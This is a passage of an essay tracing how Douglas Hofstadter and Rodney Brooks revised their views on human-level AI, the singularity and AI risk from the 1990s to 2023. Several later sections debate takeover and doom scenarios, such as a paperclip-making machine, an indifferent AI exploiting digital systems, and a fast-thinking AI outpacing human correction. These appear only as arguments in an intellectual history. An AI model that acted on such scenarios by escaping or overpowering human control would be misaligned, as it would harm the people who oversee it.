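Hofstadter's other regular test gave a less dramatic result, but it is better evidence because he repeated it in nearly all his lectures. He played a few short two-voice pieces and told the audience that at least one was by Bach and at least one by EMI. Usually about two thirds picked out the real Bach. As a rough model, suppose a share *d* of the listeners can hear the difference and the rest guess at random. Then *d* + (1 − *d*)/2 = ⅔, so *d* is ⅓. On that model, only one listener in three could tell Bach from EMI, even though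 all of them knew they were listening for an imitation. Hofstadter adds that those who got it wrong were by no means always the less sophisticated listeners.

In the autumn of 1997, as a visiting professor at Stanford, he organised five public symposia under the title "Are Computers Approaching Human-Level Creativity?" The fourth was entirely about EMI, and its speakers included Cope and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. According to Stanford Channel's *Musical Composition Part 4*, the event included a two-hour concert in which musicians performed pieces by EMI and by famous composers without saying which was which, and the audience voted on them. This was a much fairer design than the one at Eastman because the outcome did not depend on a single pair of pieces.

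### What EMI did to the theory

EMI refuted only part of what Hofstadter had said about music in 1979. His prediction about new kinds of beauty still stood, because the program could imitate Chopin only by cutting up pieces Chopin had already written. EMI also fell slightly short of the twenty-dollar music box he had described. Hofstadter doubted that he would have accepted the mazurka as a lost work by Chopin, though he would easily have believed that a graduate student who loved Chopin had written it.

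But he had thought that only someone with feelings to express could write expressive music, and EMI had never heard any music. He had long been convinced that people are machines, but he could not bear the thought that something "thousands if not millions of times simpler" than a brain might produce the music that moved him most. When he was gloomy, he saw three possible conclusions: that Chopin, music itself, or the human mind was shallower than he had thought. He called the last of these "the ultimate affront to human dignity".

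A less gloomy possibility is that the listener supplies much of the depth. People readily read understanding into a machine's fluent words, a tendency called the ELIZA effect after a 1960s chatbot, and they may do something similar with fluent music. EMI's fragments also came from Chopin, so some of the feeling in them may have been his. This would save Chopin's reputation but not Hofstadter's idea of music as a message between souls, because a listener who cannot tell whether anybody sent the message cannot know that it is one.

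Hofstadter was surprised that hardly anyone else in his audiences minded. Pierson thought the shock to the Eastman professors was "truly a thing of beauty". Hofstadter thought it was close to blasphemy for Cope to describe an EMI piece as a completion of the piano sonata Prokofiev left unfinished at his death.

### Among the futurists

Hofstadter was already thinking about machines that might succeed us before he heard EMI. He told Horgan that around 1993 he wrote an essay called "Who will be we, in 2493?" Moravec had called such machines our "mindchildren". Hofstadter asked whether they would count as "us" the way our great-great-grandchildren will.

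Hofstadter's theory makes it hard to defend what most people would say, that a great-great-grandchild counts as one of "us" and a robot does not. If a person is a pattern, DNA is not a special way of passing it on, and a machine steeped in human music and jokes might preserve more of us than a biological descendant who had never come across either. Rubin later asked whom Moravec and Kurzweil meant by "we" in order to object to them, but Hofstadter considered the question open. It was not urgent in 1993, since the title allowed five hundred years, but a few years later he changed the date to 2093.

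Hofstadter also sought out people he disagreed with. On 1 April 2000, the year after his symposium at Indiana, he brought Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy to Stanford for a free public debate. Callison-Burch's announcement, *Spiritual Robots Symposium*, describes the question as whether computers would surpass humans "intellectually and spiritually" within a few decades.

Hofstadter set out his reservations in a paper, "Moore's Law, Artificial Evolution, and the Fate of Humanity", and presented them on 13 May 2006 at the Singularity Summit, also at Stanford. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, was mainly responsible for the event, according to Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*. Most of the other speakers took the idea more seriously than Hofstadter did. Upcoming's listing, *Singularity Summit at Stanford*, names Kurzweil as keynote speaker and also includes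 Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the transhumanist Max More.

Hofstadter spoke second. Science and Reason's *Is the singularity near?* (2006), a blogger's report from the audience, described him as "one of the less hostile skeptics". The blogger thought Hofstadter's best point was that the subject needed much more rigorous discussion, and agreed with it. The blogger saw little science in Kurzweil's ideas but still rated him as possibly the most rigorous thinker there apart from Sebastian Thrun, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory and talked mostly about a self-driving car.

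In a 2007 interview with *American Scientist*, Hofstadter explained why he kept going to these events even though he found that world "unsavory". He said that the books of Kurzweil and Moravec mixed solid ideas with crazy ones so thoroughly that the two were very hard to separate, as if someone had blended a lot of very good food with some "dog excrement". He also said that these were smart people with some good ideas.

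### What he rejected in 2007 and 2008

Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder interviewed Hofstadter in September 2007, and the English version appeared in June 2008. The interview is the fullest record of what he thought in those years.

Hofstadter said he could not be sure that human-level AI would ever happen, but he supposed that it eventually would. He also did not argue that copying a mind into a computer was impossible. Kurzweil expected trillions of tiny robots to travel through the brain's blood vessels and report on its wiring, so that a computer could run the result. Hofstadter pointed out that he had once written much the same story. In "A Conversation with Einstein's Brain", the data fill an enormous book and a person does the processing by hand. He also noticed that Kurzweil's plan would make cognitive science unnecessary, because nobody has to understand a brain to copy it. He objected that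 a mind alone in a computer would go crazy, since it needs a rich world and other minds to share it with, but he acknowledged that Kurzweil planned to provide both.

Hofstadter thought the singularity was possible but rejected Kurzweil's timetable. He told Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder that Kurzweil's vision was "Centuries, at least" away, though he said he did not know and was no futurologist. He gave no date to *IEEE Spectrum* either. In the magazine's June 2008 report, *The Singularity*, he said that it might happen someday, but that life and intelligence were far more complex than its advocates seemed to believe, so he doubted it would happen "in the next couple of centuries". Others in the report went much further. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, said that a runaway growth in intelligence would never happen, and the psychologist Steven Pinker saw "not the slightest reason to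 believe in a coming singularity". Hofstadter said that if it came, the consequences would be enormous, because humans would no longer be the highest form of sentient being on the planet.

His argument from complexity was weaker than he made it sound. The brain's complexity makes it hard to understand and copy, but doesn't rule out a simpler machine that reaches the same results by another route, as Deep Blue had done in chess and EMI, to some extent, in music. Hofstadter knew this well, since he had spent years telling audiences about EMI, yet he still expected to wait centuries.

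Hofstadter's wishes may have influenced his prediction. He told Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder that Kurzweil's terror of death clouded his scientific objectivity. But he also said he was "very glad" that AI still had "a very very long ways to go", and that he would have been "extremely upset" if researchers had come anywhere close to human intelligence, because he would have lost respect for humanity. Both men predicted what they hoped for, Kurzweil that the machines would arrive soon and Hofstadter that they would arrive late. That is a reason to examine both men's arguments carefully, though it doesn't show that either was wrong.

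Hofstadter had no doubt that the singularity would be bad. He said Kurzweil's future would "spell the end of human life" and that he would not want to be there. He found the wish to live forever in a computer selfish, described its advocates as "overgrown teen-age sci-fi addicts", and said the scenario gave him the creeps. He also claimed to be the real optimist. Kurzweil might be cheerful about technology, he argued, but anyone who thinks engineers will match the human mind within decades must have a low opinion of the mind.

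So Hofstadter already feared both that the human mind is shallow and that machines would supersede us. These are different fears. A simple program that wrote mazurkas as good as Chopin's and did nothing else would confirm that the mind is shallow, but it would endanger nobody. If a machine a thousand times more complex than a brain took over the Earth, that would be a catastrophe, but it would leave his high opinion of human depth intact. EMI had aroused the fear of shallowness. The fear of being superseded appears in the 1993 essay and the remarks about Kurzweil, and Mitchell recalls that Hofstadter kept saying he did not want it to happen in his children's lifetime. Neither is quite the fear that occupied Yudkowsky's institute, which was that a powerful machine might do terrible harm because its designers had given it the wrong goals.

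That may be why he said little about what anyone should do. He asked for a more rigorous discussion but did not call for a ban or suggest ways to control such machines. He left the subject out of *I Am a Strange Loop*, his 2007 book on the self. He told *American Scientist* that the singularity "sort of disgusts me", and that he was writing for people alive now, who still had human bodies. He conceded that his questions about what an "I" is might be out of date in thirty years, but said that AI at that level did not "seem on the horizon".

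## Brooks becomes a critic of singularity and doom forecasts, 2007–2022

Brooks gave the keynote speech at the second Singularity Summit, in San Francisco on 8 September 2007, sixteen months after Hofstadter spoke at the first. He told the audience that machines with general intelligence were coming. Ten years later he was calling belief in the singularity a "techno religion" and blaming fears of AI partly on Hollywood plots.

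### What he accepted in 2007 and 2008

Brooks called his talk "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event". According to a partial transcript in *The Panasonic Professor*, by the blogger goatchurch (2007), he started from his hosts' definition of the singularity, the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, and did not dispute that it would happen: "Notice I said 'when', not 'if'."

Brooks did dispute that the singularity would be sudden. He said that films about the future add one new thing to today's world, but the real world will have changed in many other ways before anyone builds a general intelligence. He compared forecasters to the Parisians who watched the first hot-air balloon in 1783. In *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, Corwin (2007) recalled his point that those Parisians had no basis for thinking about aircraft noise or crowded skies. Brooks also said that people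 might not be clever enough to build such a machine.

People would have changed too, because many would have implants. A press report reproduced in *I think I saw this movie* (2007) quotes Brooks as saying that "who is us and who is them" would become a different sort of question.

Brooks even used Kurzweil's favourite kind of argument, extrapolation from exponential growth. Lamis (2007), in *Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*, reported that Brooks had fitted a formula to Apple's music player, the iPod, in which $400 bought 10 × 2^(year − 2003) gigabytes of memory. He predicted that by 2020 an iPod would hold every film ever made. He also found exponential growth in robot vehicles. In 1978 a robot cart took six hours to travel 20 metres by itself. In 2005 Stanford's car Stanley drove a desert race of about 212 kilometres in a similar time. That is roughly ten thousand times as far,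 or about thirteen doublings in 27 years, about one every two years.

The following June, Brooks (2008) wrote up his position for *IEEE Spectrum* in *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot*. He expected people to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the range of abilities a person has, but strongly suspected that they would not do so before 2030. The machine would need the object recognition of a two-year-old child, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought developing these abilities might take ten years or a hundred. He also repeated that people would stay a step ahead of their machines by merging with them.

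Some believers in the singularity expected a utopia and others a war with the machines. Brooks called their arguments plausible but far from certain. He also suggested that computation might be the wrong way to think about the brain. Vinge, replying in the same issue, agreed that this could be a "showstopper", but he thought that several routes to the singularity, such as improving human brains directly, did not depend on a computational view of the brain.

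So in 2008 Brooks rejected a sudden intelligence explosion and Kurzweil's dates. He still accepted human-level AI, a gradual singularity and the merger forecast.

### "Relax"

By November 2014 Brooks had lost patience, and he used the website of his company Rethink Robotics to answer warnings from the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking that AI might wipe out humanity. He probably published the post on 10 November, since Motherboard reported that it went up on a Monday and Robohub reprinted it on Tuesday 11 November as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*.

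Brooks's advice was "relax. Chill." He thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI emerging in the next few hundred years. A malevolent machine would need intentions of its own and an understanding of human goals. He wrote that the Roomba had perhaps more volition than any other robot at work in the world, yet did not know that people exist. It detects dirt from the sound of particles banging around in its suction system and circles until the noise dies down. But it treats a person as one more obstacle and does not know that it is cleaning someone's house.

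Brooks had much less evidence for his timescale. He cited an analysis of 95 predictions of human-level AI by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. They found no difference between expert and non-expert predictions, and a strong tendency to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess", which applies equally to his own guess of several hundred years.

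Brooks kept moving his own estimate for human-level AI further into the future. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), he said that machines as intelligent and conscious as people were well over a hundred years off. According to Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018), he thought that in 2029, Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, machines would be only as smart as a mouse. In an interview with Martin Ford for the 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence*, he named the year 2200, but by May 2019 he wished he had said 2300.

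Brooks explained why in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, a post about self-driving cars. He argued that a machine with general human abilities could certainly drive a car, so AGI cannot arrive before self-driving cars do. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected those cars to take 30 to 50 years to spread. But Brooks confuses the ability to drive with the widespread use of self-driving cars. A laboratory could have a machine that drives as well as any person long before such machines are common on the roads. Brooks himself told Ford that it takes about 30 years to get from a laboratory demonstration to a practical product.

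Over eleven years, Brooks's estimate went from "10 years, or it may take 100" to nearly three hundred years. But he acknowledged in 2015 that image-labelling software had improved much faster than specialists expected.

### Seven ways to get AI wrong

Brooks's fullest attack was *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, published on 7 September 2017. It addressed forecasts of human-level AI, the singularity, machines whose values do not match ours, and machines that actively want to destroy us. Brooks blamed mistakes in these forecasts on seven habits of thought.

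Three of these are about speed. People overestimate a new technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The US military began launching GPS satellites in 1978 to place bombs precisely, and it nearly cancelled the programme repeatedly. GPS now helps synchronise the electricity grid and helps farmers decide which seeds to plant where.

Brooks also said people suffer from "exponentialism", and he returned to the iPod as an example. The formula for iPod storage that he had shown the Singularity Summit gave about 160,000 gigabytes for 2017, but the largest iPhone that year had 256. Customers had stopped asking for more storage once a player could hold anybody's whole music collection.

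Brooks also argued that people wrongly assume new systems are adopted everywhere as quickly as they are on websites. He had seen factories still running Windows 3.0, which Microsoft released in 1990. The day he wrote this, Tesla was advertising for technicians to maintain a type of controller that dates from 1968.

Brooks also thinks people treat future AI as magic, much as Isaac Newton might have treated an iPhone. Newton could not have explained the phone, so he could not have guessed its limits. He might have wondered whether it could turn lead into gold, and he would not have known that it needed charging. Brooks thinks people also imagine future AI arriving in a world otherwise like today's. In the film *Blade Runner*, for example, a detective uses a coin-operated pay phone to call a robot that he can hardly tell from a human being.

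The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky used the term "suitcase words" for words that have many meanings packed into them. "Learning" is one example. Learning to use chopsticks is very different from learning a tune, and neither is much like machine learning in 2017, when engineers prepared special data and a special program for each new task.

The remaining error, which Brooks had already described in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), is to infer general competence from a single performance. People make this mistake because the inference usually works on other people. If a stranger looks at a photograph and tells you that it shows people playing Frisbee in a park, you assume that the stranger also knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies, that people cannot eat one, and that a three-month-old baby cannot play. You will nearly always be right,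 because anyone who has lived among people and parks long enough to recognise the scene has learned these things too.

In 2017 a program could give the photograph the same caption, but it could not answer questions at all. It had learned only to match patterns of pixels to captions, so a correct caption was no evidence that it knew anything else about Frisbees.

The network in Brooks's earlier example, which correctly labels a photograph of a baby, might not have understood the picture. It could estimate how likely each pixel was to be part of the baby, but it could not rule out that pixels at opposite edges of the picture both belonged to the baby. If you cut up the photograph and rearranged the limbs, the network might still label it "baby", and it could not tell a robot where to hold the bottle.

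Hofstadter made this mistake in 1979, when he assumed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent. One of Brooks's readers objected that the inference also fails for toddlers, who may correctly call one thing purple and then look blank when asked the colour of another. Brooks answered that he meant adults. He was right about the systems he described, but we cannot infer from his argument how long machines will stay so narrow, and newer ones can answer the Frisbee questions.

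### The case against doom forecasts

Brooks argued that nobody needs to prepare for dangerous AI yet, mainly because progress is not automatically exponential, deployment is slow, people will adjust machines as they go, and "superintelligence" is too vague to refute.

Brooks's argument about exponentials is well supported. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, held because a chip only has to detect whether a charge is present, so engineers could repeatedly halve the number of electrons without changing the result. Nothing similar drives AI research. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, took thirty years to develop, and Brooks says that nobody foresaw its success.

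This seriously weakens the case for Kurzweil's timetable. It weakens the case for Good's intelligence explosion less, because that needs only a machine that is good at designing machines. Brooks replied that in 2017 no program understood a page of code as well as a student after one month of classes, but this doesn't rule out later programs doing so.

Unpredictable progress also makes long forecasts as hard to defend as short ones. Suppose that human-level AI needs four more breakthroughs as big as deep learning, and that these arrive at random, one every thirty years on average. The expected wait is 120 years. But the number of breakthroughs in the next fifty years then follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 50/30, or 5/3, and the chance of getting at least four is

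1 − e^(−5/3) × (1 + 5/3 + 25/18 + 125/162) ≈ 0.09.

These numbers are invented, but they show that someone who expects human-level AI to take more than a century can still give it a 9 per cent chance of arriving within fifty years, and few people would ignore a 9 per cent chance of a disaster.

The premise about deployment is true of factories. Brooks used it against a well-known thought experiment in which a machine told to make paper clips takes over everything it can reach to make more of them. He called this a "nutty fantasy", arguing that people will be worrying about the physical wiring of factories for decades. But a capable machine could be dangerous without rewiring anything, by exploiting weaknesses in the digital systems society now depends on. Brooks told Ford that he worried about the security of these systems, and that criminals, states or lone hackers could exploit the same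 weaknesses.

Brooks's third premise is that there will be time to correct mistakes. He wrote that long before anyone builds an evil superintelligence, there will be merely annoying machines, then "really grumpy" ones, then ones somewhat less intelligent and belligerent than the superintelligence. This is a sensible account of how engineers have made most technologies safer, but it assumes that each stage lasts long enough for people to react. In *What about the Singularity?*, the AI professor Kuipers gives a reason to doubt that. He says that electronics run six to eight orders of magnitude faster than the brain, and imagines that his laboratory builds a human-level AI around noon one Friday and everybody leaves to celebrate with the computers still on. If the AI thinks a million times faster than a person, it will have done nearly 8,000 years of thinking by nine on Monday morning. Kuipers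 grants that the brain does far more things at once than any computer, so the real advantage might be much smaller.

The premise also assumes that machines will show bad temper before they become dangerous, but people worried about AI mostly fear that machines will be indifferent to humans. One commenter in *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI*, a 2014 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, agreed with Brooks that nobody was likely to build an intentionally evil AI, but complained that he had not directly addressed machines that do not care about people.

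In 2017 Brooks argued that a machine clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. A reader answered that it could understand without caring. Brooks replied that to trick people the machine would have to know what they want and need. The reader granted this but said that the machine still had no reason to care. The reader seems right, since a successful fraudster understands his victims very well without caring about them. Brooks also pointed out that people have lived with horses for thousands of years without proving any theorems about them. But people are more intelligent than horses, and the worry about superintelligence is that people would be less intelligent than the machines.

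Brooks's complaint about vagueness is fair to some of his opponents. When he doubted that AI would be dangerous, people told him that he did not understand how powerful it would be. Nobody can refute people who can answer every objection by imagining a cleverer machine. But some versions of the worry do not depend on unlimited power. In the 2017 IEEE Spectrum survey, Bostrom described the problem as how to keep an AI behaving as intended while its intelligence increases. Engineers can start to study that on weak systems. Brooks also found the idea of superintelligence definite enough to work towards. In July 2018 he published four essays called "Steps Toward Super Intelligence", and in the third he identified seven abilities that AI still lacked.

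We can't be sure a future machine will be safe if we don't know what it will be like. Brooks told IEEE Spectrum that he had no qualms about human-level AI, because the world would have changed so much by then that there was "no point in qualming". The economist Robin Hanson expected human-level AI to take about as long as Brooks did, perhaps two to four centuries. But he compared the change to the invention of farming, and said that people without qualms about anything that big "really aren't paying attention".

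Another reader of the 2017 essay objected that similar arguments could be used to dismiss global warming. Brooks answered that there had long been data on global warming, but there was no evidence at all that superintelligent machines were possible. The evidence does differ, but Brooks believes that people are machines and that human-level AI is possible in principle, so to rule out anything smarter he would need a reason to think human brains are the limit.

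LessWrong commenters disagreed about whether safety work should wait if AI was far off. One, who also expected AI to take a long time, still thought the work should start early because it would then be more likely to succeed. The commenter admitted that much of it, though not all, had to wait until researchers knew which approach to AI would work. Another commenter thought that safety research was probably mostly premature.

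Brooks reasonably argues that people who prepare too early may prepare for the wrong thing. He told Ford that when Parisians first saw balloons, they worried about the passengers' souls getting sucked out. This argument supports spending little on early research, but in 2014 he went further and called worrying about intentionally evil AI "an immense waste of time". His own third premise depends on somebody doing the adjusting, and safety researchers were asking to begin.

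### What became of the merger forecast

Brooks seems never to have withdrawn the merger forecast, but he stopped making it. In *The Robot Invasion Is Coming* (2010), he looked forward to an "Augmented Olympics" but talked mainly about replacing body parts as his generation wore them out, a more modest idea than putting the internet into healthy people's heads. In the 2014 essay he left merger out altogether, although he had used it to counter the same fear since 2000.

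Brooks had chances to return to the idea of people merging with machines. In an interview from the mid-2010s, Joanne Pransky of *Robotics Business Review* asked him whether people would one day connect to robots directly through the brain. He said nobody had invented the right interface yet and he did not know what it would be. In the 2017 IEEE Spectrum survey, Kurzweil, not Brooks, argued that the best way to keep AI safe was "to essentially merge with it".

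Brooks mentions brain implants once in the seven-errors essay, when he makes fun of the film *Bicentennial Man* for showing a humanoid robot's owner reading a printed newspaper at breakfast. He suggests that the film-makers might have imagined, among other things, a direct neural connection to the internet instead. In *My IEEE Spectrum Columns and Articles*, a later list of his writing, he summarises the 2008 essay as saying that we are all machines and all robots, and does not mention merger.

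Brooks was more willing to disown an older remark. In the 1997 documentary *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control*, he had said that a world of intelligent machines might not need people. He later told the BBC that nobody could expect him to stand by something he said "during a long day of filming 20 years ago".

His doubts about uploading a mind to a computer hardly changed. In 2017 he pointed out that biologists had known the full wiring of a tiny worm, with 302 neurons and 7,000 connections, for about thirty years, but a project to simulate it was not yet half finished. He advised anyone relying on an upload to "hold off on dying for another couple of centuries". The transhumanist Max More replied that he too was sceptical about precise dates, and that uploading might take 200 years. Brooks was not sure that a digital version of a person could ever be equivalent to the original. But he still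 held the first premise of the merger argument, telling another reader that people are machines made of biomolecules.

Without the claim that people would merge with machines, Brooks's reassurance depended much more on how long AI would take to develop. In 2008 he could say that people would be safe even if AI advanced quickly. From 2014 his argument required AI to be far away, or at least to develop slowly enough for people to correct it.

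### Why he changed his emphasis

Brooks gives his reasons in *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, an earlier essay in the same series as the seven errors. He thought that AI was in a bubble, that company marketing had confused people about what robots could do, and that well-meaning academics were frightening them about the wrong things. He also appealed to his own experience, writing that the companies he had co-founded had put more AI into more robots, in more kinds of work, than anyone else ever had.

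His main example was the Fukushima nuclear power plant, where three reactors melted down after the tsunami of March 2011. Brooks visited the plant in April 2014, seven months before he told everyone to relax about AI. Japan was famous for humanoid robots, but Brooks says that teams of about six people operated them from off stage, and that the robots were no use in the disaster. His company iRobot sent six much simpler machines. They opened doors and sent back pictures of dials so operators could read the pressures inside. They could also plan paths and retrace their steps when they lost contact, which was about as much AI as robots could use reliably in such a place.

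This experience explains why he writes so much about deployment and reliability. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Brooks (2021) concluded from such cases that nearly every successful use of AI either has a person somewhere in the loop or does very little harm when it fails. But his experience does less to explain when he became a critic, because by September 2007 iRobot had already sold more than 2.5 million home robots and had about a thousand military ones in the field, and he was still saying "when, not if".

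Commercial interest doesn't explain the change either, because Brooks was already selling robots before 2007. A robot manufacturer does have good reason to calm the public, and MIT CSAIL's *Former CSAIL director's fear* (2014) quotes a magazine article in which Brooks warned that there might be too few robots to go around.

The rise of doom forecasts fits the dates better. In 2007 Brooks told enthusiasts to expect something slower and stranger than they had in mind. By 2014 famous people were telling the public to be afraid, and he opened his essay with their warnings. He said a talk by the writer Sam Harris, who warned that people might lose control of AI, partly inspired the seven-errors essay. Brooks had argued with Harris beforehand and noted down six fundamental errors during the talk.

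Brooks's new set of opponents can explain why his criticism became much sharper, but not why he moved his estimate for human-level AI from perhaps a hundred years away to nearly three hundred. He attributed that change mainly to the slow progress of self-driving cars and of research on general intelligence.

Brooks does not say he changed his mind. In 2017 he referred readers who wanted to know his position on the singularity to both the 2008 and 2017 issues of *IEEE Spectrum*, and admitted only to having been "a little snarky" in the second.

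## Hofstadter comes to expect what he feared, 2014–2025

In May 2014, six months before Brooks told the public to relax about AI, Hofstadter told about 20 Google engineers, "I am terrified." He still thought it would be a very long time before machines matched people, and he kept saying so in print until 2022, but in 2023 he thought it might take five years.

### The Google meeting

Mitchell attended the meeting and opens her 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, with it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who had recently left Microsoft to help lead Google's work on machine intelligence, had organised it so that some Google researchers could talk with Hofstadter. Several of them said that *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had drawn them into AI. Mitchell's quotations of Hofstadter come from an interview she did with him afterwards, and she says they match what he told the engineers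 in content and tone.

Hofstadter described his failed prediction about chess and his shock at EMI, then turned to Google, which had hired Kurzweil. He was "very skeptical" of Kurzweil's singularity, but he thought that perhaps only the timescale was wrong, and that people would notice nothing until computers were suddenly smarter than they were. "We will be relics," he said, and he did not want his children to be "left in the dust". He ended by telling the engineers he was horrified that people were "rushing ahead blindly and deliriously".

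The engineers looked mystified. They had heard most of this before, and several expected human-level AI within 30 years. Mitchell was confused too, and talked to Hofstadter about it later. She concluded that he was afraid intelligence, creativity and emotion would prove too easy to produce, not that AI would become too smart or too malicious. A "bag of tricks" would then explain what he valued most in people. If a small chip could trivialise minds like Chopin's and Bach's, he told her, "it would destroy my sense of what humanity is about."

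This explains his reaction to EMI well, but it leaves out his worry, which Mitchell also quotes, that his children will become relics. That is a fear of being overtaken. Hofstadter had both fears in 2014, as he had in 2007, but he didn't think machines were likely to overtake anyone soon.

### Trick questions, 2018 and 2022

Hofstadter's articles from these years are much calmer. In "The Shallowness of Google Translate", published in The Atlantic on 30 January 2018, he tested the program with sentences chosen to expose its mistakes. A 2018 blog post, *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation*, reproduces the simplest of them, which describes a couple's house where everything comes in pairs, including "his car and her car", two sets of towels and two libraries.

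French possessives agree with the thing owned, so *sa voiture* can mean "his car" or "her car". Google Translate wrote "sa voiture et sa voiture", which doesn't show that one car is the man's and the other the woman's. It also turned the woman's one library into several. A French speaker would see the problem at once and add *à lui* and *à elle* to show whose car was whose.

Hofstadter also tried harder passages in French, German and Chinese. The Chinese passage came from the playwright Yang Jiang's book about her family, and Hofstadter (2018) reprints it with his own translation in *South Study Walking*. *Don't blame Google Translate*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, remarked that he was criticising the program for not translating as well as he does. That complaint is fair for the literary passages, but the sentence about the cars is a better test of understanding because anybody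 who speaks both languages can translate it correctly.

He explained that when he translates, the words first call up scenes and memories, and he looks for words in the other language only after that. He saw no fundamental reason why machines could not translate jokes and novels, but thought they would have to be "as filled with ideas, emotions, and experiences as human beings are". In 1979 he had reasoned about chess and music in the same way, inferring how a machine must do something from how people do it. He believed that machines capable of such translation were "extremely far away", or at least, he added, he "fervently" hoped so.

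By 2022 he had a stronger program to test. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, an article for The Economist, he reported some nonsensical questions that he and his colleague David Bender had put to GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. GPT-3 gave the world record for walking across the English Channel as 18 hours and 33 minutes, and dated the Golden Gate Bridge's second journey across Egypt to October 2016. It also answered that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that the Andromeda galaxy would break into an infinite number of parts if a grain of salt were dropped on it.

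Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was talking about. He thought most people never noticed this because they asked questions whose answers were already in publicly available text. Brooks had made nearly the same point about the program that could caption a photograph of people playing Frisbee.

But these questions test both whether GPT-3 can recognize nonsense and whether it will point it out. GPT-3 was trained to continue text plausibly, and a question about a record is usually followed by the record. A program might have some knowledge of bridges and still play along, as a child may if you ask what fried eggs eat for breakfast. It would have been better to tell GPT-3 that some of the questions were nonsense and ask it to point them out. In a forum post, *douglas hoftstadter concerned about ai xrisk*, the writer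 remembers being convinced at the time that GPT-3 could get the questions right with some changes to the prompt, but does not remember the details. The writer later tried a few of the questions on GPT-3's successor, GPT-4, which got them right.

That was an informal check on a handful of questions, but it matters because Hofstadter had said that networks might eventually recognise absurd questions if they combined language with sight, hearing and physical action. GPT-4 recognised them within about a year, after training mainly on text.

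He expected consciousness to take longer. A conscious system would have to know its own behaviour, strengths and weaknesses as well as people know theirs, and he thought this was "at least decades away". He immediately asked readers not to hold him to that, saying that his record as a forecaster was not impressive and that he had neither expected nor wished to see machines do so much in his lifetime.

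Both articles are about whether the programs of the day understood anything, whereas in 2014 Hofstadter had been talking about what later programs might do. He could consistently believe that human-level AI was far off and that it would be dreadful, so the articles don't show that he was hiding his fears from the public. Still, someone who read only the articles would have come away reassured. One such reader, the New York Times columnist David Brooks, begins his column *'Human Beings Are Soon Going to Be Eclipsed'* by recalling how happy the 2018 article had made him.

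### The interview of June 2023

Hofstadter announced on a podcast that he had changed his mind. In Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*, released in late June 2023, he told Amy Jo Kim that he had learned about computers around 1960, when a single typing error could ruin a program. AI seemed to him the art of making very rigid systems act as if they were fluid. He had assumed that this would take hundreds of years, and that machines would slowly approach the human level without ever passing it.

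Then machines began to do things he had thought were out of reach. He listed Deep Blue's victory at chess, programs that beat the best Go players, improving translation, sensible answers to difficult questions, and poetry. He described the effect on his "whole intellectual edifice" as traumatic. He did not mention Kurzweil's curves. Kurzweil's scenarios had frightened him for years, but he was not persuaded until he watched programs work.

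ChatGPT and similar systems are feed-forward networks, in which artificial neurons are arranged in layers and each layer passes its results only to the next. This had "completely surprised" Hofstadter, who said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of a network whose neurons fire in only one direction. It still made no sense to him, and he said this just showed that he was naive. His theory explains his surprise, because a strange loop needs something to travel back round, and he could see nothing doing that in these networks.

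In 2023, Hofstadter said that GPT-4 still made too many mistakes for anyone to call it more intelligent than people, but that its successors might be far more intelligent "very soon". Part of him said five years, part said 20, and part had no idea, whereas in 2007 he had said "Centuries, at least".

He feared that the systems would destroy humanity, which he called "certainly conceivable" without saying how or why. He also feared that people would survive but no longer matter much beside something "as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches". He talked far more about the second outcome, and once said it almost felt as if people deserved to be eclipsed, because they forget things, confuse things and contradict themselves all the time.

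He also said that if people handed over to their successors across hundreds of years, "that might be okay". This fits his 1993 essay, which had put those successors five centuries away. In 2023 he was terrified because the handover seemed to be happening within a few years, "like a tidal wave".

So Hofstadter mainly changed his estimate of how soon human-level AI would arrive, though his friends might have said that he had turned against AI, as Marta's friends said of her. He had always thought that human-level AI was possible in principle, and he had thought since at least 2007 that Kurzweil's future would be bad.

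Hofstadter did not propose doing anything about it. When Kim asked whether anything in history had frightened clever people in the same way, he immediately answered "Fire", and added that we may already have set the forest alight and that he saw no way back. He did not discuss how engineers might give such machines the right goals, which is what most AI safety researchers work on.

Wishful thinking cannot explain Hofstadter's 2023 forecast, because he dreaded the outcome he predicted, whereas in 2007 he had predicted what he hoped for. He told Kim that he was "pretty down" and that not much brought him joy, and this mood might have influenced his forecast. But he said the machines' progress, which was real, had caused his depression.

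### Four statements in three weeks

Hofstadter's own articles that summer gave a different impression. A week before the podcast appeared, his university had emailed everyone, encouraging them to experiment with generative AI. Hofstadter (2023) replied with horror in *Generative AI Should Not Replace Thinking at My University*, published in The Atlantic. He called chatbots "a grave menace to our entire culture and society", but wrote that, as far as he could tell, they had not understood anything they had taken in, at least not as an intelligent person would. Friends had recently sent him two ChatGPT "proofs" of Fermat's last theorem, with errors he considered middle-school level.

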